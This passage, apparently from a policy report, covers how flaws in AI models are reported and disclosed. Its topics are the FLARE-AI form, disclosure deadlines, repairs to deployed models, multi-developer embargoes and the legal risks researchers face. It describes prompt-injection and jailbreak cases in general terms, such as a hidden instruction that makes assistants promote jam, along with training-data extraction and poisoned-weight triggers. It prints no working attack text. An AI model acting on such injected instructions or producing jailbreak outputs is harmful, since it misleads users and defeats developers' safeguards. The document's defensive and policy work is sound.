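In the policy field, the reporter must explain why the behaviour counts as a flaw, for example because the developer promises in its documentation that its assistant will ignore instructions in documents it reads.

Longpre and Appel also want people who report flaws to be able to discuss the repair with the developer while staying anonymous, which the plain email address that many companies offer does not allow. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre says that people who found a flaw at the time usually either emailed the developer and never heard about it again or posted it on social media to shame the company, and that neither ensured a repair.

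Because a standard form would still leave the treasurer with four recipients, the 2025 proposal included a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone who could act on it, including data providers, app developers and the sites that host models.

### Twelve forms compared

Several of the same people then built a working system, FLARE-AI, and released it in July 2026. They first compared twelve existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts the fields in each system and the kinds of information they cover. The table lists seven of the twelve, with FLARE-AI for comparison.

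| System | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bugs | 4 | 7 | 11 | No |
| OpenAI, harmful content | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 | No |
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | 10 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 | Yes |

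A longer form does not always cover more kinds of information. OpenAI's seven-field form covers more than the company's form for harmful content, which has about twice as many fields. FLARE-AI's high count is less impressive because its designers also wrote the list of categories being counted.

Most of the reporting systems collected only a model's name or left the other details to an open text box. Developers said this was not enough, because a model such as Claude has several versions and modes and can be accessed in several ways. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients considered this critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

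Only three of the twelve systems allowed anonymous reports. Eight, including Anthropic's, Google's and one of OpenAI's, had procedures for sharing reports with other organisations, but the team found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. If the treasurer had told only assistant A's developer about the jam, she could not have relied on B's developer hearing about it.

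### Short forms and long forms

Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI developers or model hosts, and others came from universities, bug bounty platforms, incident databases and coordinators such as CERT/CC. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found.

People who report flaws wanted a short form and warned that too many required fields would put reporters off, but those who receive the reports wanted more detail. Some developers asked for a way to identify the exact conversation, and for the reporter's country because their legal duties depend on it. Academic researchers objected that the person who finds a flaw often can't know some of the answers, such as whether training data or hidden instructions caused the behaviour.

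FLARE-AI's report form has only six required fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. Many of the other questions depend on earlier answers. For instance, reporters see questions about an attacker's aims and resources only if they think someone could exploit the flaw on purpose. They can answer "unknown" to some technical questions, and contact details are optional.

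This is a sensible compromise, but the steps to reproduce the flaw and the figures on its frequency are both optional. A treasurer in a hurry could send a valid report without either, and the developer of assistant B would have little chance of seeing the flaw. For any flaw in a model's output, a standard could also require the number of tries and the number of successes, which a reporter could add in seconds. Incidents should be exempt, since nobody should have to repeat a harmful conversation to report it.

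How much a long form deters people from reporting is still a matter of opinion. Longpre and colleagues based the design on what experts told them, and left it to later research to measure how it affects the number of reports and the speed of triage.

### The jam report, step by step

On FLARE-AI's first page, the treasurer answers three yes/no questions. She answers no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, because the jam purchase hurt nobody. She answers yes to whether someone with bad intentions could use it, because a fraudster could hide a request for donations in the same place. She answers no to whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Her first two answers make this a vulnerability report. If the fraudster had already collected money, it would be a security incident report.

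She then enters her contact details and the affected systems. She knows the versions of assistants A and B, but has to choose "unknown" for the model inside Tidebook. The site links to the developers' usage policies for the systems she has chosen, so she can look for a rule the behaviour breaks. The field for this is labelled "potential policy violations". The designers added "potential" because the earlier label, "policy violations", sounded like an admission by the reporter.

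Next she chooses the kind of harm, describes the flaw and rates its severity separately for an individual and for society. Researchers had asked for separate ratings because a slight bias or falsehood may barely matter to one person but do serious damage across millions of conversations. She adds the steps, her counts and the saved replies, with a note explaining each file, and gives her plans for publication.

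In the eighth and last step, the site turns her answers into a file that other programs can read. One available format is JSON-LD, which gives every answer a label with a published definition. Software at CERT/CC could then find the affected models without a person reading the description, and convert the report to CERT/CC's own format.

Labelled fields can still contain wrong answers, as the paper's own sample report shows. The sample describes the extraction of a layer from two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but its field for the affected system lists only GPT-3.5-Turbo. A program that searched this field for ada would miss the report. The sample also marks the flaw as having caused real harm, although the reporter found it through testing. Real reporters will make similar mistakes, so someone still has to compare the labelled answers with the description.

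The site then suggests recipients based on her answers. For the jam, these might be the developers of A and B, CERT/CC and a public database of flaws. She would have to add C's developer herself, because a program that selects recipients from the list of affected systems would leave out a model that passed her test. She can also keep the file without sending it to anyone.

### Material that is illegal to possess

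A finder should normally attach evidence, but in many places it is illegal to possess or send child sexual abuse images, even as proof that a model produced them. Of the twelve systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters any guidance about this, although Google's programme for AI vulnerabilities directed researchers to a separate channel for illegal content in one instance.

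If the treasurer had answered yes to the third question, FLARE-AI would have stopped the standard submission and directed her to the appropriate authorities. The consulted experts suggested bodies such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Reporters may describe the problem differently, so FLARE-AI also shows the guidance when someone selects a related category, such as harm to children.

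Child-safety organisations had recommended a second, cleaned-up report that would name the model and the type of risk but contain no prompts or images. Longpre and colleagues instead describe a system that blocks these reports entirely. That protects the reporter, but the developer may not learn through FLARE-AI that its model can produce the material. The cleaned-up report would let the developer find out, provided it had no free-text box where someone could paste the prompt.

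### CERT/CC and the public databases

CERT/CC handles AI flaws through VINCE, the online platform it already uses to coordinate between reporters and software vendors. Finders could report AI problems to CERT/CC before FLARE-AI existed. In Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, Greg Touhill of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, said such reports went through its normal vulnerability process.

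According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's staff review reports from FLARE-AI together with the institute's AI Security Incident Response Team. If a flaw warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that the team includes machine-learning practitioners as well as network engineers.

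CERT/CC could fill in the details the treasurer lacked by asking Harrow which model it rents, then asking that model's developer which other customers might have the same problem. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI response team, says CERT/CC can also issue CVE identifiers and public vulnerability notes. If the jam injection did not qualify for an identifier, CERT/CC could still publish a note, as it did for Cylance.

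Public databases have a different purpose. The AI Incident Database collects cases that have appeared in the news, so the jam would not belong there unless it caused harm that a journalist reported. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that also tracks real events. Its entry *AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerabilities Leads to Cybersecurity Breaches in 2026* (2026) combines a year's rise in the number of software flaws discovered with the break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and its summary is AI-generated. Such an entry may help a government follow trends, but a developer could not use it to reproduce a flaw.

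AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, is a more natural place for the jam, but it also lists many ordinary software bugs. Six consecutive entries from 2026 are advisories about programs built around AI, such as a WordPress plugin with a missing permission check, and at least five of them already had CVE identifiers. A database like this is most useful for model flaws that have no other public record.

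Developers and incident databases should receive different versions of the report until the flaw is fixed. The hidden sentence would help B's developer fix the flaw, but in a public database it would also help readers exploit it. FLARE-AI's designers plan to give developers the full technical details and give databases only the public information.

### Use since the launch

The launch announcement, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), describes the site as a demo. The site delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced the file and a list of recipients, so the treasurer would have had to send most copies herself. The ICML paper describes automatic delivery to organisations chosen from a list of dozens, but this was still a plan when the site launched.

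Nobody appears to have published how many reports FLARE-AI has produced, how many recipients now accept them or whether any led to a repair. Carnegie Mellon's account of the link with VINCE gives no case count. Part of the reason may be that FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Recipients would therefore have to supply some of the figures.

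The security company Mindgard's *Disclosures* lists 156 vulnerabilities in AI products that it reported to 24 vendors, which accepted 132 and patched 98. These are the company's own figures, and they include flaws in ordinary software, such as an NVIDIA tool for running models. They show that most reports from a specialist can lead to a repair without a shared form, but they don't show what would happen to a report from a non-specialist.

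### Too many reports

If FLARE-AI becomes popular, its recipients may struggle to keep up, and many of the reports may not be serious, warns Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026). Sending each report to several recipients makes the problem worse, since a false report sent to twelve organisations may waste an analyst's time at each one.

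Software maintainers already have this problem. At curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the share of bounty reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to under 5% by 2025, according to Sims in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*. More recent reports are often accurate but trivial. Michael Aiello of OpenAI said in October that most AI-generated reports to open-source projects are "likely real bugs of some degree", but that some maintainers have stopped accepting them because they can't check hundreds. He advises finders to check the quality of a finding, write a report one person can read, and spend their own resources on coordinating the disclosure, according to Otto (2026) in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice*. The treasurer could manage the first two, but she would need someone like CERT/CC to coordinate the disclosure.

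Each of the usual defences also stops some good reports. Apple limited the number of reports a researcher could have open at once, which initially blocked a seven-person firm, Bynario, from reporting a serious macOS flaw, one of more than 50 it had found in three weeks with ChatGPT. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) describes how the bounty platform HackerOne began to require proof of identity after a surge in reports. The survey had counted Anthropic's form, which HackerOne hosts, among the three that allowed anonymity, so that number may now be lower. The makers of Firedancer, a program for the Solana cryptocurrency network, make researchers destroy one unit of the currency for each report they want considered for a bounty. That would deter a treasurer reporting a jam advertisement, though a professional might accept it.

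HackerOne also uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates. Duplicates are harder to recognise among model flaws, because two prompts with no words in common may exploit the same weakness. Researchers who tested FLARE-AI asked for software that compares the meaning of reports, but the paper's list of major design changes does not include it. A site that stores no reports could not easily compare them, so the recipients would have to.

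A detailed report could make the first check take much less staff time. If the treasurer supplies the exact text, the version, the settings and a success rate, the developer's software could run the test 60 times and count the replies that mention jam before any person reads the report. This would filter out reports of invented flaws, whether a person or a machine wrote them, without requiring the reporter to prove her identity or pay a deposit. It would work less well for jailbreaks whose answers an expert has to judge.

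## How long should a flaw stay private, and what counts as a fix?

Once a developer has confirmed a report, the finder has to decide how long to wait before publishing. In software, the usual wait has been about 90 days, which gives a vendor time to write and test a patch and get it onto users' machines. The developer of a hosted model doesn't have to get a patch onto users' machines, but often can't say when the flaw is fixed.

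### Why 90 days, and why finders are shortening it

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, popularized the 90-day deadline. It added a 14-day grace period in 2015 after talking to vendors. In 2020 it began to wait the full 90 days before publishing, even if a vendor fixed the bug in 20 days (Willis, 2020). From 2021, it gave vendors that met the deadline 30 more days for their users to install the patch.

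In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security analyst Himanshu Anand lists four assumptions behind the disclosure deadline: the finder is probably the only person who knows about the bug, anyone else who finds it will also take their time, the vendor has a head start in writing the patch, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a released patch into an attack on unpatched machines. Anand thinks language models have made all four false. When he reported a bug that let people buy from an online store for free, he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. With a model's help, he turned published patches for the web framework React into a working exploit in half an hour.

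Project Zero has reached a similar conclusion and now publishes bugs 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix exists. It has dropped the extra month, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic is moving faster and, from January 2027, will give other companies 30 days to fix high and critical vulnerabilities that its models find in their software, and 45 days for the rest, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports. These deadlines generally do not apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.

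Project Zero ignores severity when it sets a disclosure deadline, because attackers are as likely to find a minor bug as a serious one. Vendors replied that a harsh deadline could make them fix Project Zero's bugs before more severe ones reported by others. Both points are sound, and they suggest that the deadline should depend on how soon someone else will find the flaw, while vendors should use severity to decide what to fix first. For models, testers can sometimes estimate the chance of rediscovery. FAR.AI's random search found a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58, so that jailbreak is unlikely to stay secret for three months.

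Active attacks shorten an embargo more than anything else. Anthropic allows seven days for a vulnerability that attackers are already using. It also aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply. Embargoes run longer when a fix is slow to build or install. Project Zero gave extra time for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processors, and Anthropic will negotiate a schedule for critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), its policy for flaws it finds in other people's software, leaves the timeline open-ended by default.

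A short deadline doesn't help if nobody has time to fix the flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, so that share should rise. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". On a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), a maintainer of several large projects wrote that the large number of private reports was causing accidental leaks. Developers were also pasting embargoed reports into public AI services to get through them faster. The maintainer proposed handling reports in public from the day they arrive.

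For a hosted model, the main difficulty is deciding when the private period should end. OpenAI asks people who report vulnerabilities in its own systems to keep the details private while it works on a fix. That is reasonable for a missing permission check, but work on a jailbreak may never end. Project Zero stopped negotiating over whether each bug was fixed because it had too many bugs to handle that way. A set publication date would spare people who find flaws in models the same argument, though the developer would still have to show its users that the repair works.

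### Repairing a deployed model

Changing a filter is usually the quickest technical repair. A developer can block a known phrase within hours. Training a classifier to recognise a whole technique takes longer, although Anthropic did it for Fable 5 in under three weeks. Filters also block legitimate requests by mistake, and there can be many of these even when the error rate is low. If one request in 100,000 is an attack and the filter wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless ones, it blocks about 100 harmless requests for every attack attempted.

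Testers need attacks that a filter's designers did not use to build it to find out whether the filter stops variants. If 300 fresh variants all fail, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the success rate for variants of that kind is below 1%, but it sets no limit for other kinds. A developer can keep a filter when the model changes, because the two are separate, but the filter may protect the new model less well. A more capable model may understand a disguised request, such as one in an obscure code, that neither the old model nor the filter could decode.

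Changing the product or its interface can take from hours to months, and users lose a feature. Harrow could make its assistant ask for confirmation before issuing a refund, or stop it from opening links in event descriptions. This kind of repair is the easiest to check. If the assistant has no way to send data outside the company, no hidden instruction can make it do so, and testers can confirm that the route is closed with ordinary software tests instead of thousands of prompts. The repair still works when Harrow changes the model, but it fails if a new tool reopens the route, so Harrow should repeat the test whenever it adds a tool.

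Further training changes the model itself, so it protects every product that uses the new weights, including those without a good filter. It will probably take weeks, because the developer has to check that the model hasn't become worse at other tasks or started refusing harmless requests. Testers should switch the filters off, or they won't know whether the training or a filter stopped an attack. They should also try methods unlike the reported one, because training can hide a flaw without removing it, as OpenAI's did with ChatGPT's memorised text. The next model may start from different weights that lack the fix, so the developer has to keep the examples used in the training, train the new model on them, and rerun the old attacks before release.

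Account controls restrict who can reach a flaw without fixing it. A ban or a limit on requests takes effect in minutes. If an attack works 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, cutting an attacker from 20 attempts to five lowers the chance of at least one success from 64% to 23%. The attacker can get around the limit by opening more accounts, and only the developer has the logs needed to check for this. Limits also restrict honest heavy users, and identity checks would exclude people who cannot or will not prove who they are. Account controls do little against prompt injection, because the attack runs through the victim's account.

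Of the five repairs, only withdrawal is certain to remove a flaw in a hosted model, but unlike the others it leaves every user without the model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours. It is worth verifying a withdrawal by trying each route to the model, because ChatGPT's 2023 leak apparently still worked through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI had blocked it in the app. A developer that plans to bring the model back still needs one of the other four repairs.

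Spring and colleagues would call most of these measures mitigations, not fixes. The label matters less to a buyer than evidence that the measure works, and outsiders can collect only some of that evidence. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic describes giving government testers its safeguard designs, a list of known vulnerabilities and direct access to the classifiers' scores. The scores are particularly useful for checking a repair because they show how narrowly a filter blocked a prompt, which testers can't tell from the block alone. A tester who sees a score just over the limit knows which variant to try next.

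The industry has no agreed pass mark for such tests. FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak would be a poor choice, because a developer could get below it by cutting a jailbreak's success rate from 90% to 70%, and attackers would still get most of what they wanted.

The Zero Day Initiative, a bounty programme that buys software vulnerabilities and reports them to vendors, sets shorter deadlines for flaws that exist because an earlier patch failed. Its normal deadline was 120 days. Under the rules it introduced in 2022, vendors get 30 days if the bug is critical and the programme expects attacks, 60 if the old patch gives some protection, and 90 for less severe bugs, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022). A similar rule for AI models would discourage developers from blocking one prompt and closing the report. But almost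 any model repair can be bypassed by some variant of the original attack, so someone would have to decide whether a later jailbreak is a variant or a new technique.

### When several developers share the flaw

Suppose the finder of Lullaby, the fictional jailbreak from the scoring examples, had kept it off the forum. Lullaby works on four developers' models. If the finder tells only one developer, the other three developers' models stay exposed, and the first developer's fix may reveal the flaw to attackers. The content-delivery company Fastly argues in *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* that attackers can probe a newly deployed filter, see which requests it now blocks, and infer the flaw behind it. They could then try the jailbreak on the models without the filter.

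Telling everyone creates the opposite risk. If each organisation has a 98% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that four all keep it is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. For thirty, it is only about 55%. In practice the chances are not independent, since one careless message can reach many people, but the calculation shows why the number of organisations told matters so much.

In October 2026 an embargo of this size broke down. PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, had two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, and the PHP Foundation planned to release the fixes on 22 October. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the foundation's timeline. On 20 October the flaws' CVE numbers spread online. That evening Calif, the firm that had reported the flaws, accidentally published a video of an attack. The foundation made the release a day earlier, but Chainguard,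 a software supplier, shipped the fix more than six hours before the new time.

One of the people who posted the numbers was a consultant who had no part in the repair and had received the warning without the conditions attached to it. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* quotes the consultant as saying "My contact had told me there was no embargo", and reports the consultant's explanation that the contact had heard the same from someone else.

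CERT/CC has a protocol for cases with many participants, called Vultron. Householder (2022), in *Designing Vultron*, gives each participant three linked state machines, which are lists of possible conditions with rules for moving between them:

- The report can be received, valid or invalid, accepted or deferred, and finally closed.
- The embargo can be absent, proposed, active, under revision or over.
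- The state of the case consists of six yes/no facts. Three can differ between vendors: whether the vendor knows of the flaw, has a fix ready, and has deployed it. The other three are the same for everybody: whether the public knows, whether an exploit is public, and whether attacks are happening.

In Lullaby's case, developer A might have deployed a filter while B is still testing one, C is checking the report and D has postponed work on it. All four are under the same embargo. If a stranger then posts Lullaby on a forum, the flaw is public and the embargo ends for all of them, however far C and D have got. If the finder offers a 45-day embargo and A wants 90, under the protocol they start with 45 and treat A's request as a proposed extension, so that an embargo is in place while they negotiate.

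CERT/CC intends Vultron to cover how people should behave as well as the messages their software exchanges. PHP's embargo needed both. Putting the embargo terms in a standard field would have made the report harder to pass on without them, but nothing could have stopped someone from mentioning the numbers to a friend. Vultron's treatment of repairs fits models less well, because it counts a fix as either ready or not ready, and a filter that stops most versions of Lullaby is only a partial fix.

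### OpenAI's five stages applied to models

After the PHP repair, OpenAI proposed a five-stage plan for critical flaws in widely used software (described in Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). The table compares each stage with what a flaw in a hosted model would need.

| Stage | Widely used software | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm and repair | Maintainers and partners build a fix, then use frontier models to look for variants and ways around it | Carries over almost unchanged |
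| 2. Give some organisations a head start | Distributors adapt the fix, hosting providers test mitigations, security firms write filters | Carries over for cloud services that offer the model and for companies such as Harrow that may need to switch off a tool |
| 3. Bring in government | For PHP, the White House, CISA and foreign partners | Carries over for flaws that could help with weapons or serious cyberattacks |
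| 4. Widen the circle | More distributors, providers and operators prepare | Mostly unnecessary, since the developer updates everyone |
| 5. Support users after release | Responders publish guidance while operators install the patch | Becomes monitoring, with a retest after each model update |

Searching for variants in the first stage is probably more valuable for models than for software, because a flaw in a model has so many variants. The plan's main weakness for a transferable flaw is that it leaves the final decisions to maintainers. PHP has maintainers, but Lullaby affects four competitors, and none of them can decide for the others. A coordinator such as CERT/CC would have to propose the date and could not enforce it.

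OpenAI would choose who hears early by three criteria: how far an organisation can protect others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can handle sensitive information. By these criteria, the developer of the most capable model affected by Lullaby would hear first, along with a coordinator, because that model could do the most damage. The other developers whose models failed the finder's test should hear within days, and they need the prompt itself. Harrow needs to know only that it should turn off refunds for a while, and can hear later. A large developer could misuse the third criterion to keep a small rival uninformed. OpenAI's plan would apply the same criteria to comparable organisations, which offers some protection if someone neutral decides which organisations are comparable.

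It is less clear whether A should hold back its filter until B, C and D are ready. Fastly thinks early mitigations betray everyone else, although its post criticises a competitor. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early PHP release, which he had made available to the public as well as customers. Attackers can compare a patched program with the earlier version, whereas a hosted filter shows them only refusals, and only if they are already trying something similar. For most jailbreaks, A should therefore deploy its filter once it works and say nothing about it until the others are ready.

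### When nobody can recall the copies

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer can release a better version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one, but existing copies keep the flaw. Even ordinary software gets patched slowly. A month after the PHP repair, more than half of some 50 million exposed servers still lacked it, according to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). PHP 8.1 and earlier versions get no official fix.

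The owners of those servers would benefit from updating, but with a jailbreak, the person running the model is the attacker, who has good reason to keep the old copy. An embargo therefore can't work as it does in software, where each week of delay lets more people update before the flaw becomes public.

The main argument against publishing is that attackers can benefit indefinitely. A working prompt helps people who lack the skill to find one, and it may also work on hosted models that resemble the open one. If someone has poisoned the weights so that a secret phrase causes bad behaviour, publishing the phrase lets anybody trigger it in every copy still running.

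But a skilled attacker with the weights gains little from a published jailbreak, because they can already retrain the model to stop refusing or run it without any filter. Secrecy also harms the honest companies that run the model. If Harrow used open weights and nobody told it about a prompt injection, it would not know to add a filter, remove a tool or choose another model. Publication warns people who are about to build on the weights and puts pressure on the developer to improve its next release.

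How much to disclose, and when, depends on who could act on the information. For prompt injections and poisoned weights, the people running copies of the model are the victims, so they need to know promptly which files are affected and how to protect themselves. They rarely need the trigger phrase. For a jailbreak that helps only people misusing their own copy, there is much less reason ever to publish the prompt. A short embargo is still useful if hosted models share the weakness, because their developers can repair them before the details come out.

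### Announcing a flaw without the method

Both hard cases point towards partial publication, in which the finder announces that a flaw exists, and perhaps how severe it is, but withholds the method. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of a limited form of this, in which it names the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a bug (Willis, 2025). Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page was still listing new bugs in November 2026, including several reported to Apple on 30 October. The page gives neither severity nor technical details. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had "mixed feelings" about the change, although he had been one of the firmest defenders of full disclosure.

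PHP2Shell offers some evidence of what happens when a flaw is only partly known. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that after the CVE numbers leaked, French public bodies and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could patch them. False claims about the severity score and release date also spread. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the release, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and then millions. The leaks included a video as well as the numbers, so nobody can separate their effects, but withholding the details seems to have held back most attackers. Amazon had still recorded an attempt on 17 October, before any of the known leaks.

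Knowing only that a hosted model has a jailbreak does little to help an attacker, since everyone assumes that every model has some. It helps more if the model has resisted every public search, because attackers learn that further effort can succeed. Naming the kind of harm can also reveal more than the finder intends. If Nasr and colleagues had announced in August 2023 that ChatGPT could leak its training data, anyone who had seen the strange output posted on Twitter might have realized that it was training data.

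Outsiders also can't check a partial announcement. A finder could exaggerate a flaw, and a developer could dismiss a serious one as minor, as each side accused the other of doing over Fable 5. A finder can publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full report, and later use it to prove what the report contained when the hash was published. But the hash doesn't show how serious the flaw is. To establish that, a coordinator or government tester would have to read the full report, repeat the attack and publish a severity rating under its own name.

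## What do researchers risk by reporting a flaw?

The people who write disclosure rules assume that finders can safely admit what they did. Anyone who reports a jailbreak has to show the developer that they got its model to give forbidden answers, often using an account in their own name. Government testers and hired security firms have permission to do this, but an outsider's only contract with the developer is usually the terms of use, which forbid it.

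### What an outsider can lose

Suppose the treasurer, having found the jam injection, asks chat assistant A how to make a poison, just to see whether it will refuse. It gives her the recipe. She now has something worth reporting, but she has also broken the rules, because probing a model for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out.

Many terms of service also prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Cohen and Sherrets warn in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that broad readings of these phrases can deter researchers. If the treasurer writes a script that repeats her question 40 times so that she can report how often it works, she may break a second rule.

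The developer can close the treasurer's account without going to court. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening account bans. The treasurer could manage without one chat assistant, but a research group would lose access to the model it studies. The developer could also sue the treasurer, and in the worst case a prosecutor could charge her with a computer crime.

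Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not name any researcher whom an AI developer has sued or banned for reporting a jailbreak, so the danger may be smaller than people fear. But the fear alone can stop researchers from reporting flaws, and nobody can count how many reports go unsent as a result.

### Federal prosecutors and the hacking law

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy protects people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith.

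The treasurer's test of the jam injection probably fits that description, since a fraudster could use the same weakness. Her poison question is harder to classify, because NVIDIA would say the model was working as designed and had no vulnerability. A test for bias against foreign surnames fits even less well. The argument over which flaws count as vulnerabilities therefore affects a finder's legal position as well as the CVE list.

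Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, said in January 2026 that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI systems, but the department had not issued further guidance, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

Even for ordinary security research, the policy restrains only federal prosecutors. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy has no effect on civil claims under the same act or on state laws against unauthorised access. A developer could still sue, and a state prosecutor could bring charges. The department has archived its announcement under a general notice that the contents may be out of date. That does not mean it has withdrawn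 the policy, which CyberScoop still treated as current in January.

### The 2024 copyright ruling

Researchers may also risk violating copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally makes it unlawful to get around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work (final rule, Federal Register, 2024). The law covers software as well as films. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office.

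Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers get past access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias, and let them share their methods. HackerOne supported an exemption for good-faith AI research. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the office to extend its existing exemption for security research to AI safety.

The Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024. Its general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said the problems in the petition came from the providers' terms of service and safety guidelines, not from technical locks, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Bloomberg Law quotes the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, as finding that an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns". She acknowledged that the research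 was important and suggested that Congress or other agencies might act.

This reasoning is partly reassuring, because it suggests that copyright law was not what prevented the researchers' work. But the office did not declare that work lawful, and it attributed the problem to private contracts, which it has no power to change.

The U.S. Copyright Office is considering a new round of exemptions to Section 1201. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the office sorted the requests into ten classes on 28 October 2026 and will take comments until 22 March 2027. The resulting exemptions will take effect in October 2027. Even if an exemption helped AI researchers, they would still be subject to the terms of use.

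### What a safe harbour covers

If developers' own terms are the obstacle, developers can change them. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers open broad disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours and adopt standard rules of engagement for researchers. Shared rules would let researchers know before testing what a company would accept as good faith.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that any company on its platform can adopt. It covers tests of a model's behaviour, including attempts to bypass safeguards. A company that adopts it declares such research authorised and promises not to take legal action over it, and to support the researcher if someone else does. Computer-crime laws punish unauthorised access, so written permission gives the researcher a better defence against prosecutors as well as the company.

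HackerOne also thinks a safe harbour should protect all good-faith research automatically, without requiring the finder to accept terms first. It thinks the company offering the safe harbour should not be the only judge of good faith, or be able to withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) meets these conditions only in part. Anthropic promises not to sue over good-faith research, but it decides "in our sole determination" what qualifies. If the policy changes, the old terms still apply to vulnerabilities already disclosed. Scope is a larger problem for people who find jailbreaks, because the policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models and problems with their answers. The same document invites people to email jailbreaks to the company, but anyone who does cannot be sure that the promise not to sue applies.

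Anthropic's promise also covers only legal action. The company does not promise to leave a researcher's account open, and a ban is the easiest penalty for a developer to impose.

A company's safe harbour binds only that company. To attack the assistant inside Tidebook, the treasurer needs permission from Harrow as well as from the model's developer, and Anthropic's policy expressly excludes systems that third parties own. A safe harbour also cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, make it legal to possess child sexual abuse images, or change the law in another country. Anthropic will protect the name of someone who reports a flaw, but not against a court order.

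By late 2026, Anthropic offered finders a written promise that covered ordinary security research but did not clearly cover jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt whether safe harbours elsewhere in the industry cover them either, because developers often exclude jailbreaks from their security channels. HackerOne applies its older safe harbour to every new programme by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Companies that opt in can display a badge on their HackerOne page, which a finder can check for before starting.

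### What the programmes offer

Researchers who join a developer's private programme risk much less, because the developer has asked them to attack its model. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted applicants free access to its latest model and classifiers. In return, they sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) to keep information secret.

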